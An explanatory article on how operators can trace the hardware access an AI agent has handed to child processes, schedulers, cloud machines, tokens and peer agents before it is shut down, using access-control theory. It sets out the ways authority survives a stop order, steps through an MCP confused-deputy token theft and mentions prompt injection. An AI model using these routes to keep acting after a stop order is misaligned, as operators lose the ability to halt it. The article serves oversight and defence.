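# Tracing the hardware access an AI agent has handed to other processes, services and agents before it is shut down

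## What does an AI agent hand on when it delegates hardware access?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the program that runs it, which engineers call the harness. The model by itself only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests for actions such as running a command, editing a file or opening a page. The harness sends the model a prompt, carries out the tool calls in the reply, sends back the results and repeats this until the work ends. Agents write software, train smaller models and run experiments, and for that they need hardware: processors, memory, storage, other computers, and accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning.

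An agent rarely uses that hardware alone. It starts other programs, submits jobs to a cluster, rents cloud machines and gives tasks to other agents. Each of these is a delegation, in which one program lets another use its access. Suppose an operator then issues a stop order, an authorised instruction that the agent must stop acting and lose its access. The operator can end the agent's own process in a moment, but doing so does not show how many access paths remain. An access path is any chain of processes, jobs, services or credentials through which the agent's authority can still reach a device.

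### From a model's reply to a running process

A process is one running copy of a program, with its own memory and ID number. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent starts one. The model emits a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness parses the request, starts a new process to run the tool, collects the output and returns it to the model. The new process usually runs inside a container, a group of processes that the operating system separates from the rest of the machine. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision", because the harness determines whether a call may run. Once the call runs, the model's text plays no further part, and the process has whatever access the operating system gives it.

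Most of this traffic goes through the shell, a tool that runs any command line the model writes. Zheng and colleagues recorded 144 runs of software engineering tasks, 111 with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Shell commands took 98.8% of the tool time with GLM and 80.6% with Haiku. Another 17.3% of Haiku's tool time went to a tool that gives work to a new agent instance. These figures measure time on two small models, not the number of delegations. They still show that the shell is the place to look, because one command can start any number of other programs while the harness handles only the command line, the text it returns and an exit code.

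*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of one such shell tool, which states that the harness does not track which files a command has changed and lists network calls and package installations among the possible side effects. A harness that does not track file changes is unlikely to record which devices a command opened. Containers help somewhat, although a container that needs a GPU must still be given access to it. According to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), coding agents commonly give each request its own terminal container so that requests do not interfere with one another.

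### From a process to a device

An ordinary process cannot take control of a device by itself. It has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and through a driver, the part of the kernel that knows how to operate one type of device. On Linux each such device appears in the file system as a device file, a name like that of any other file. The route then runs as follows:

1. The process asks the kernel to open the device file, giving its name.
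2. The kernel checks whether this process may open it.
3. The kernel reads a number in the device file, the major number, and calls the opening routine of the driver that has registered under it. O'Reilly's *open and release* shows this step for a sample driver. A second number, the minor number, means nothing to the kernel; as *Character Device Files* explains, only the driver uses it.
4. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a small integer that the process uses from then on in place of the name.

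A handle is a reference, kept by the operating system or a driver, that lets its holder use a device. The most common example is a file descriptor. According to Linux man-pages' *open(2)*, a file descriptor is an integer that indexes the process's own table of open files and leads to an entry in a system-wide table. The reference remains valid even if somebody later removes the file's name or points it at a different file. Deleting a device file therefore prevents new openings but leaves existing descriptors open.

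When a process creates a child process, the child receives copies of all the parent's open descriptors, and each copy refers to the same system-wide entry as the original, according to Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*. By default, the copies stay open even if the child then loads a different program, so an agent that has a GPU open and starts an unrelated tool may unintentionally give that tool access to the GPU. A programmer can mark a descriptor to close when the new program loads, but if they mark it in a separate step after opening it, another thread can start a program in between and leak the descriptor. A process can also deliberately send a descriptor over a local socket to a program that is not its child, and Kerrisk, in *unix.7*, compares the result to a duplicate of the original.

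### Reaching a device on another machine

The local kernel has no driver for a GPU in another building, so a process uses one by sending a network request to a service, such as a cloud provider's control interface. The request includes a token, which is data the service accepts as proof of permission. The service checks the token and then operates the hardware itself. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

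A process can pass a handle to another process only through the kernel, so every transfer passes through at least one common point. A token, by contrast, is just data, and Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, describe access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". Anyone who knows the string has the token. An agent can write it into a configuration file, a log or a message to another agent, and the kernel and the service that issued the token may not detect the copy.

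An agent can also delegate access without handing over a handle or a token. It sends a request to a deputy, a service that uses its own permissions to carry out requests from others. Cluster schedulers and the background services that create containers are deputies. Some designs deliberately replace tokens with requests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems in which a custodian holds the credentials and performs approved operations, so that the agent never sees a reusable secret.

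### Permission and authority

An agent can do more than a list of what it may open would show, because it can also send requests to deputies. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do to objects it can access directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, whether directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission to.

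Alan Karp gave a more everyday example in the mailing-list exchange that began with Nicol's *Permity* (2026). Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file behind a home page, but any visitor can make the server read and display it by requesting the page. The owner therefore can't rely on those permissions to protect secrets in the file. Karp added that a program's authority changes when the service it calls starts to behave differently, even if the program's own permissions stay the same.

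An agent can use far more hardware than it can open directly. It may run in a container with no device files and no permission to open any, yet still use a rack of GPUs because the scheduler accepts its jobs. An audit of device files would correctly find no direct access, but it would miss the access through the scheduler.

Researchers define these terms differently. Zhou and Zhang use "permission" for a unit of policy and "authority" for the range of resources and effects open to a user, agent or service. Nicol took permission to be what policy allows and authority to be what the system makes possible, a reading that Karp rejected. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of the older pair of terms. Miller and Shapiro's sense of "authority" is the useful one for a stop order, because the operator needs to know what the agent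 can still cause to happen, by whatever route.

In Miller and Shapiro's idealised model, "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that a program can gain access only from another program that already has it. Tracing the delegations back leads to a root of authority, the original grant from which the later ones derive, such as an operator's approval of one agent. In real systems, however, most programs also exercise ambient authority, which is permission they have simply because of the account they run under. A service can also become a confused deputy, when a requester gets it to use permissions that the requester lacks.

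### One agent, eight access paths

For example, a team asks an agent on a GPU server to adapt a language model to the team's data, compare the result with the current version and prepare it for use. By the end of the afternoon, the agent has delegated hardware access eight times.

| Path | What the agent did | What it handed on | What can still reach hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started a training run as a detached child process with the GPU device file open, so that a dropped connection would not end the run | A handle | The child process |
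| 2 | Opened the GPU device and sent the descriptor to a helper program that monitors the run | A handle | The helper |
| 3 | Shared a region of GPU memory with an inference server, the program that answers users' queries, to save copying the new model | A handle from the GPU driver | The inference server |
| 4 | Had the container daemon, the service that creates containers, start one for the evaluation tools | A request to a deputy | The container |
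| 5 | Submitted a larger training job to the cluster's queue | A request to a deputy | The job, once the scheduler starts it |
| 6 | Rented a cloud GPU machine with its own role, an identity under which the machine obtains tokens | A request to a deputy, which leads to new tokens | The cloud machine |
| 7 | Copied a token valid for one hour to a script on another computer, which fetches results | A token | The script, and anyone else with a copy |
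| 8 | Passed a benchmarking task to a peer agent that also works for another team | A request to a deputy | The peer agent, with its own access |

A human engineer with the same assignment might do all eight of these things for the same reasons, and none of them is an attack or an attempt to escape control. The middle column is slightly simplified, since the cloud machine starts as a request and ends up holding tokens.

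When the operator kills the agent's process, the kernel closes its descriptors and its children pass to init, the first process on the system (Linux man-pages, *_exit(2)*, 2025). The children keep running. A process can be set to receive a signal when its parent dies, but a newly created child does not inherit that setting. So the training run in path 1 continues, and the helper in path 2 still has its own reference to the GPU. The inference server is a separate program and is still using the shared memory. The container, the cluster job and the cloud machine were never children of the agent, and two of them are on other computers. The token works until it expires or its issuer refuses it. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent, such as the peer agent here, can continue after the agent that delegated to it has changed its plan.

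A careful harness kills more than one process. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that sends a termination signal to a command's whole process group, waits five seconds and then kills whatever remains, including any helpers that a development server has started. The signal doesn't reach a detached child that has moved to its own group, as detached children often do. Linux can also kill every process in a control group, which the kernel uses to account for a container's resources, and Zheng and colleagues point out that this works even while processes are creating new ones. Killing the agent's control group would end path 1 if the training run had stayed in it, but would not affect the token, the queue or the cloud.

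### Stopping, withdrawing and undoing

People who ask for an agent to be "shut down" may want any of three things. They may want the agent to stop sending requests to the model and calling tools. They may want its access revoked, which means that after a given moment nothing can use a device under the old grant. Or they may want its work undone, with files restored and money refunded.

Even the simplest of these is harder to confirm than it looks. In a test of his own harness, Joshi gave a command a three-second limit. The harness reported that the command had timed out, but the command kept running, completed its effect and held up the turn for 45 seconds. This was only one harness, tested by its builder, but *Stop Means Stop* (2026) also records effects that occur after an agent framework has acknowledged a cancellation.

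Stopping an agent does not withdraw the authority it has handed on, as Zhu and Wang (2026) show with a hypothetical case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. An agent places a message in a durable queue and reserves a resource with a provider. The controller then receives a successful reply to its cancellation, revokes the agent's first token and confirms that the local process has exited. All three observations are correct, but the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a real effect. Zhu and Wang list many other things that can preserve authority in this way, including child processes, sessions, timers, scheduled entries and retry records. Their case requires nothing more unusual than the queued job in path 5.

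The peer agent in path 8 has a second root of authority, the other team's grant, and may properly keep working under it after the first team withdraws its own. Zhu and Wang warn against deleting the shared worker, which destroys valid work, and against leaving it untouched, which may let the first team's withdrawn authority continue under the second team's name. Their method certifies that no new protected effect can rely on the old grant, but effects that a provider accepted before it began refusing requests under that grant remain in place.

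Zheng and colleagues observe that killing a coding agent loses the model's entire working context, which may be the only place where all eight delegations appear together, so it matters whether the operator traces them before or after shutdown. If the harness has stored a full transcript, the operator can still read what the agent asked for. However, a transcript shows the command that submitted a job or started a script, but not what that script then opened.

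## What are ambient authority and the confused deputy, and why do they hide access?

When a process opens a device file on Linux, the kernel normally checks the process's account and groups against the file's owner, group and permissions. Suppose the GPU's device file belongs to a group called "render" and the agent's account is a member of that group. When a process running under that account gives the file's name, the kernel opens the file. The process presents no token, and its request contains no reference to the operator's approval of this agent for this task.

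*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone recognised as worthy. The Unix call that opens a file works this way, because the caller chooses no credentials and the request either succeeds or fails.

### Why ambient authority leaves no record of intent

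The list of group members shows which accounts may open the GPU, but not why. An administrator may have added the agent's account months ago for another project. The kernel can log the account, process and file name each time the GPU is opened, but the entry for a training run that the operator wanted looks like the entry for a stray test that took the GPU by mistake. Nobody had to write down which accesses the agent was meant to have, so there is nothing to compare the log with.

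The instruction to the agent rarely fills this gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a user who writes "triage these tickets" states a goal, and the model infers the operations. Similarly, "adapt this model to our data" implies the use of a GPU without specifying which one, for how long or through which programs.

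Access lists seldom name individual processes instead of accounts, although in theory they could. Miller and colleagues explain that somebody has to keep the names in each resource's list current, which is hard when processes appear and vanish within seconds. Designers therefore use accounts, which change slowly. Giving a program its own account helps a little, although all running copies of the program still share it. Containers can hide device files from a group of processes, but the processes inside one container normally share whatever remains visible.

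A child process runs under its parent's account and groups unless something changes them. It can therefore open the same device by name at any time, even after the agent has terminated. If a programmer marks the parent's descriptor to close when a new program loads, the child loses that handle but can get another by opening the device file again.

This access is not among the eight paths of the worked example, because the agent did nothing to hand it on. A test server the agent started under its own account has the same access as the training run in path 1, even if the server has never used a GPU. An operator who lists the open descriptors when the stop order arrives will find the processes using the GPU but miss those that could open it a minute later.

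A file name in a log identifies a device only if nobody has since pointed that name at a different one. In the mailing-list thread *String processing errors*, Shapiro (2026) noted that Unix systems use ambient authority at every step of looking up a path, and that any step may be a link to somewhere else. He regarded this as a separate problem, since someone who can change what a name refers to can cause nearly all the same trouble.

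### Hardy's compiler

Ambient authority causes a further problem when a program acts for someone else. The standard case comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Hardy called it a nearly true story, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Any user could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
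2. The staff altered the compiler to collect statistics on the language features that people used, and to write them to a file called STAT in SYSX.
3. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory.
4. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
5. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the name of the debugging file.
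6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no permission to write to BILL. The compiler did, although the staff had only wanted it to write to STAT.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. Checking only for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code that wrote the output was correct until the staff granted the license, and finding the error would have meant examining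 every place where the compiler wrote a file.

According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from both the user who ran it and its license. It should have used the license to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two. Some applications soon needed to switch among more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for whether a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

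### The same fault with a GPU

Suppose the GPU server in the worked example has eight GPUs and a benchmarking service that all the teams use. The service runs under an account that has permission to open all eight. The operator has given the agent only GPU 3, so the agent's container shows only that one. Software in the container numbers the visible GPUs from zero, so GPU 3 appears to the agent as "GPU 0".

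The agent asks the service to benchmark the new model on GPU 0. The service runs outside the agent's container, where GPU 0 is a different chip that another team is using for training. The service opens that chip's device file, the kernel checks the service's account, and the benchmark starts. The service is now a confused deputy, even though nobody has attacked anything. The agent sent a number that was correct in its own container, and the service used its own permission to open the chip with that number outside.

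The device log records the time, the service's account, the service's process and GPU 0. If the operator issues a stop order and searches the log for the agent's account, they will find GPU 3 at most. If the agent had asked for the right chip, the log would have recorded the service and GPU 3, but still not the agent. So any deputy, confused or not, hides the requester from the log when it uses its own permissions. A confused deputy also lets the agent reach hardware nobody approved for it. The operator cannot simply kill the service, because the other teams depend on it.

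Longer chains of delegation lose more information about whose task is being done. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that gives a sub-agent only part of the task. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs in, not the user. The tool's operator can verify the credential without knowing whose task the call served.

### Naming and permission in one act

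Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability to STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability to the output file instead of its name. A user with no capability to BILL could not pass one, so the compiler would not need to inspect names.

The GPU service could work similarly if the driver allows it. The agent opens GPU 3 itself and sends the descriptor to the service over a local socket, as it did with the helper in path 2. The service then needs no GPU permission of its own for this request. The two numbering schemes also no longer matter, because the descriptor refers to the device the agent opened. Miller and colleagues consider Unix file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. The main difference they see is that how far a descriptor can spread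 depends on the access list that controls the socket.

Linux also uses the word "capabilities" in a different sense, for a fixed set of flags that give a process broad powers, such as changing the owner of any file on the system. These flags are ambient authority because a process does not select one when it acts. An operator who finds "capabilities" in a container's settings cannot use them to identify a particular GPU.

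Capabilities make access easier to trace because passing one is an event the system can record, with a sender, a receiver and an object. A child process that inherits group membership produces no such event.

### The dispute over capabilities

Access lists and capabilities can record the same permissions, but they work differently. In a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells, an access list is a column and a set of capabilities is a row. Many computer scientists therefore thought the two were equivalent, which Miller and colleagues call the "Equivalence Myth". The table describes only one moment, and it omits both the rules by which its entries change and the way a program refers to a resource. With an access list, programs pass a resource's name separately from the permission to use it, as happened with the name BILL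 at Tymshare.

Critics of capabilities also complained that nobody can limit how they spread or take them back. Miller and colleagues reply that both complaints hold only if capabilities are like keys, which a holder can copy for anyone. In most capability systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, and a designer can add an intermediary that can later cut off access.

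The critics' picture does fit bearer tokens, such as the one in path 7, rather well. A script has to present its token, so the authority is not ambient. An operator who replaces group membership with bearer tokens gets an explicit grant for each request, but still cannot list the copies of a token.

Miller and colleagues do not claim that removing ambient authority is enough to prevent confusion. A program that holds many capabilities might try each one until it gets access, and it would then be as confused as Hardy's compiler. A deputy also has to keep track of what each capability is for. A GPU service that pooled every team's descriptors and used whichever one worked would have the same fault.

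Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, went further and proved limits on what capabilities can do. They wrote a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner, and some owners have more authority than others. An attacker may insert code at one point in a program. Their definition compares the final contents of memory. Take any attacker code *c* and any protected location *r*, and let *H*<sub>*c*</sub>(*r*) be the value left in *r* when the program finishes. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for every such *c* and *r*:

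- *H*<sub>*c′*</sub>(*r*) = *H*<sub>*c*</sub>(*r*) for any other attacker code *c′*, so the attacker has no influence on the value.
- Some attacker code, running alone with only the attacker's authority, could have left the same value in *r*, so the attacker needed no deputy.

Ordinary access control stopped none of the attacks tested. Capabilities stopped the compiler attack because the attacker could never obtain a reference to the protected file, but other attacks still got through.

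| What the attacker controls | Example | Do capabilities stop it? | Does full provenance tracking stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the deputy writes | The compiler overwrites the billing file | Yes | Yes |
| The value the deputy writes | A web server copies an attacker's input into a protected database | No | Yes |
| A condition the deputy tests | A program writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on the attacker's true or false | No | Yes |
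| A value written through a reference already in memory | The deputy follows a stored reference to a protected location | No | Yes |

In the last three cases the deputy already has the capability, and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent every attack if the deputy's code and the starting memory contain no references to the protected locations. They concede that this restriction would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

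Their alternative, provenance tracking, labels each value according to the least trusted party that influenced it and blocks writes of low-trust values to protected locations. A faster version follows only copied values and misses the attack with 41 and 42. The full version also follows the conditions that a program tests, and it prevents every attack in their language. However, it runs slower and blocks some harmless programs. It also requires a programmer to mark the code where low-trust influence is legitimate, such as the code that calculates a bill for compiling from the user's source file.

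I think these results matter more for agents than for compilers. An agent reads web pages, files and tool results, any of which may contain text that steers the model. This attack is called prompt injection, and Surapani and colleagues class it as a form of the confused deputy.

If text on a web page leads the agent to run somebody else's job on GPU 3, the agent uses a GPU it was entitled to use. A capability would show which grant the job relied on, but only a record of what influenced the agent would show that the page led it to run the job.

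### How the Model Context Protocol treats deputies

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for requests between an agent's software and the servers that offer tools. Such a server is often a deputy, because it passes requests to another service, such as a cloud provider. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the agent's software is a client that makes requests on behalf of a resource's owner, and an authorization server issues tokens for use at the MCP server.

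The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for that server and forbids it to pass the client's token on. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's own issuer. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a server that forwards tokens it cannot read may be unable to tell its clients apart, and that the service receiving those tokens may log the requests under an identity other than the forwarding server's.

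The same guide describes a confused-deputy attack on an MCP server that has a single fixed ID at an outside service and lets new clients register themselves:

1. A user approves the MCP server at the outside service, which stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, gives a return address that the attacker controls, and sends the user a link.
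3. The user clicks. The outside service finds the cookie for the MCP server's ID and skips the consent screen.
4. The MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and acts as the user.

The outside service receives the same ID for every client, so it cannot distinguish a new client from the one the user approved. The guide requires the MCP server to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and ask the user about any new client before contacting the outside service. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that the July 2026 revision discourages this kind of self-registration in favour of published descriptions of each client. The list of approvals also helps with tracing because it links a user's consent to a named client.

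The blog post *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) criticizes the June 2025 version for banning forwarding without offering a standard way to log in to the further service. It says developers responded by configuring servers with a fixed secret, and gives the official servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe as examples. If several agents share such a server, the further service receives the same secret for all of them. The 2026 rule requires a separate token, but that token need not name the agent. If the agent had rented the cloud machine in path 6 through such a server, the provider's log would show the server's credential, and only the server's own records could connect the rental to the agent.

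These token rules do not cover every tool. WorkOS notes that authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol. Under the version of the specification before the July revision, local servers that communicate through standard input and output were supposed to take their credentials from the environment instead. According to the security guide, local servers run with the same privileges as the client. A local tool server is therefore often another child process with the agent's ambient authority.

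### Who may act, and for whom

An access list shows who may use a device. After a stop order, the operator also needs to know on whose behalf each use took place, which the list was not designed to record. The agent's benchmark is running on GPU 0, but the access list for that GPU names the benchmarking service, not the agent. Removing the agent's account from the list for GPU 3 would not affect that benchmark. The same problem arises with the container daemon in path 4, the scheduler in path 5 and the peer agent in path 8, because each acts under its own identity.

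Surapani and colleagues recommend that organisations record which tools each agent can call, which sub-agents it can create and who is accountable for it. The operator can use this inventory to see which deputies to check, but needs the deputies' own request logs to find the actual uses. If the benchmarking service starts a new process for each request and records the caller next to the process ID, the operator can match that record to the device log and stop only the agent's benchmark. If one long-running process handles all requests, the device log shows the same process ID for each. The operator can then compare only the times, and may be unable to tell apart two requests that overlap on the same GPU.

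## Can the full set of access paths be computed at all?

An operator with a stop order may want to know which access paths exist now, or which ones could appear if the remaining programs keep delegating. A list of current paths is enough if the operator can cut them all at once. If cutting them takes an hour, the training run and the helper can pass access on in the meantime, so the operator also needs to know which new paths they could create.

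Computer scientists have studied possible future access since the 1970s. One of their first results was that no general method can compute it.

### The access matrix and the safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe a system by its access matrix, the table of permissions mentioned earlier. Its rows belong to subjects, which are active things such as processes, and its columns to objects, which may be files, devices or other subjects. After the agent in path 2 sends its GPU descriptor to the helper, part of the matrix looks like this:

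| | Helper | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | send | own, use |
| Helper | | use |

Programs can change the matrix only through a fixed set of commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, performs a list of basic operations without loops or branches. There are six operations: enter a right, delete a right, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject and destroy an object. A command for lending a GPU could read:

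```
command LEND(lender, borrower, device)
  if own in (lender, device)
  then enter use into (borrower, device)
end
```

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can enter a given right into a cell that did not already contain it. If so, the matrix "leaks" that right. Some leaks are acceptable, such as lending the GPU to the helper. Harrison and colleagues suggest finding the harmful ones by deleting from the matrix any subject that the analyst trusts not to pass the right on.

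In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara consider it a mistake to remove trusted subjects from the matrix, because other programs may still use them as intermediaries. They keep trusted subjects in the matrix and only forbid them to start changes. This matters for a stop order, because an operator who deletes a trusted cluster scheduler from the analysis also deletes every path that runs through it.

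### Why no algorithm answers every case

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, under a fixed table of rules. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof turns any such machine into an access matrix:

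1. Each tape cell becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that tests for the old state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
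4. When the machine moves past the last cell used so far, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that represents the final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every matrix would therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. There is even a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

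Restricting the commands helps only if the restrictions are severe. The question becomes decidable if each command performs just one operation, but creating a file and becoming its owner takes two. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* identifies two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about this one-operation case, but neither invalidates the general result. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that Harrison and Ruzzo later forbade all deletion. Safety remained undecidable even when each command could make only two tests, and became decidable when each could make only one.

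### The take-grant model

In the same year, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the question is not only decidable but quick to answer. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, developed this approach, which became known as the take-grant model. It replaces the matrix with a graph. Subjects and objects are nodes, and an arrow from one node to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Instead of letting designers write any commands they like, the model has four fixed rules, which only subjects can apply:

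- **Take:** if *x* has the "take" right over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* has over *z*.
- **Grant:** if *x* has the "grant" right over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has over *z*.
- **Create:** *x* can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can give up rights that it has.

Suppose the agent in path 2 sends its GPU descriptor to the helper and then closes its own copy. The helper can now use the GPU. The agent has only a grant right over the helper, because it can send things to it, and a list of current access would show the agent with no GPU. The agent can get the GPU back in four steps, which follow an example in Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*:

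| Step | Action | New arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent creates a mailbox | Agent → mailbox: take, grant |
| 2 | The agent grants the helper the right to put things in the mailbox | Helper → mailbox: grant |
| 3 | The helper grants the mailbox its right to use the GPU | Mailbox → GPU: use |
| 4 | The agent takes that right from the mailbox | Agent → GPU: use |

Suppose the agent has also granted a fifth node, a logging program, a take right over the mailbox. If the operator kills the agent after step 3 and the mailbox survives, the logging program can take the right to use the GPU, even though neither the agent nor the helper sent it that right directly.

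An analyst can tell from the starting graph whether a right can spread, without searching for these steps. If all the nodes on a chain of take and grant arrows are subjects, any right that one of them has can reach all the others, whichever way the arrows point. The agent and the helper form such a chain, so the agent can regain the GPU. The conditions are stricter when the chain includes passive objects, but they still depend only on the starting graph. New nodes can help rights travel along existing connections but can't join unconnected parts of the graph. The test therefore takes time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows in the starting graph, even though programs may create nodes without limit.

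This test assumes that every program cooperates. Snyder also defined theft, in which a program gets a right that none of the right's original holders grants to anyone. The agent cannot steal the GPU in this example, because theft would require a take right over the helper, which nobody has, so step 3 depends on the helper's cooperation. But an operator should be cautious about relying on the helper to refuse, because a program can be tricked into handing over a right it was supposed to keep, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

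### What the 1976 result means for real systems

A real computer has finite memory, so it can create only finitely many processes and files. That makes the safety question decidable, but not necessarily easy. A matrix with ten subjects, twenty objects and four rights has 800 yes-or-no entries, so it has 2<sup>800</sup> possible states. Harrison and colleagues proved that even when no subjects or objects can be created, the question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

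These are worst cases, and real systems don't let people write arbitrary commands. Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable whenever owners decide who may use their resources. They give an algorithm that decides safety for an older scheme by Graham and Denning, in which, for example, every subject but one has exactly one owner. Its running time grows with the cube of the input size. Harrison and colleagues had also warned against reading too much into their theorem, saying it only meant that people had to study restricted or individual cases.

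The theorem is therefore a poor reason to give up on tracing an agent's access. It rules out a method that works for every possible system, but an operator only has to analyze one server, one cluster and a few cloud accounts. The harder task is to describe them correctly. An analyst who draws arrows only for open descriptors, for instance, leaves out ambient authority and will get a quick but incomplete answer. Bishop distinguishes a "safe" model from a "secure" system, which must also implement the model correctly. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that the take-grant model can find security flaws in existing systems, but only with extensions.

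### What a snapshot can miss

Listing current access requires no prediction, but it does require a starting graph, and an operator who collects that graph piece by piece can miss paths.

Even on one machine, a scan can miss an access path that changes while the scan runs. Suppose the operator's tool lists the helper's open descriptors and then the agent's. If the agent sends the GPU descriptor to the helper and closes its own copy between the two readings, neither list contains it. Pausing all the processes during the scan avoids this, but an operator cannot pause the cluster, the cloud provider and the network together.

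Zhu and Wang describe the same problem between two services. One service sends a job request and correctly reports that it has no work left. The other has not yet received the request, so it also correctly reports that it has no work, and the job starts a moment later. Accurate reports from both services therefore do not establish that no work remains unless somebody matches every message sent with a record of its arrival, rejection or expiry.

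Bearer tokens, such as the one in path 7, are harder to trace because copies can remain hidden indefinitely. Bishop uses separate rules for the movement of rights and information, since someone can show a document to a person who has no right to open it. Those movements can't be separated for a bearer token, because anyone who reads the string gains the access it grants. An analyst therefore has to follow every route the string could have taken, as well as the take and grant arrows.

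Even a complete list of who can reach what omits how they got that access. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases. In both, an organisation has authorised one agent, which has authorised a second. In one case, the organisation has also authorised the second agent directly. The agents have the same access in both cases, but if the organisation withdraws its grant to the first agent, the second should keep its access only if the organisation also authorised it directly.

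Choi and colleagues prove that for *N* agents below the organisation, at least 2<sup>*N*(*N*−1)/2</sup> patterns of grants can look identical in this way and still require different decisions later. For eight agents, that is about 268 million patterns. Telling them apart takes only 28 bits, which are easy to store, but no scan can recover those bits if nobody recorded the grants.

### Two worlds that look the same

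Some services do not reveal which tasks they still have pending. Suppose the peer agent in path 8 answers messages but cannot list its pending tasks, and its operator offers no way to block tasks that came from the stopped agent. Zhu and Wang compare two cases. In the first, the peer agent has finished the benchmark and has nothing left to do for the stopped agent. In the second, it has one delayed request that will start another benchmark at midnight. Until midnight, an outside observer cannot tell the two cases apart.

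A method for declaring that no access remains is sound if it never declares this while a path still exists, and complete if it always declares it when none exists. No method limited to this evidence can be both, because the evidence is identical in the first world, where no path exists, and the second, where one does. If the method declares that no access remains, it is wrong in the second world, and if it refuses, it fails to recognise the first. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the method would still give each answer with the same probability in both worlds.

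The argument differs from the 1976 theorem because the analyst in the two worlds lacks a fact that computation cannot supply. Harrison and colleagues assumed that the analyst knows the entire matrix and all the commands, and showed that computation may still not settle the question.

The proof is simple and depends almost entirely on the premise that the service is opaque. It does not apply if the service can produce a complete list of pending requests, or if it has a fence that refuses every request made under the withdrawn grant. It also does not apply once the grant has passed an expiry time that the service reliably enforces. Zhu and Wang tested their own protocol without any outside provider, so their experiments do not show how many real services are opaque in this sense.

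### Exact lists, upper bounds and unknowns

An exact list contains every path that exists and no others, while an upper bound contains all of these but may also include paths that do not exist. An upper bound is safe for a stop order in the sense that an operator who closes every path on it will miss none, but they may stop someone else's work.

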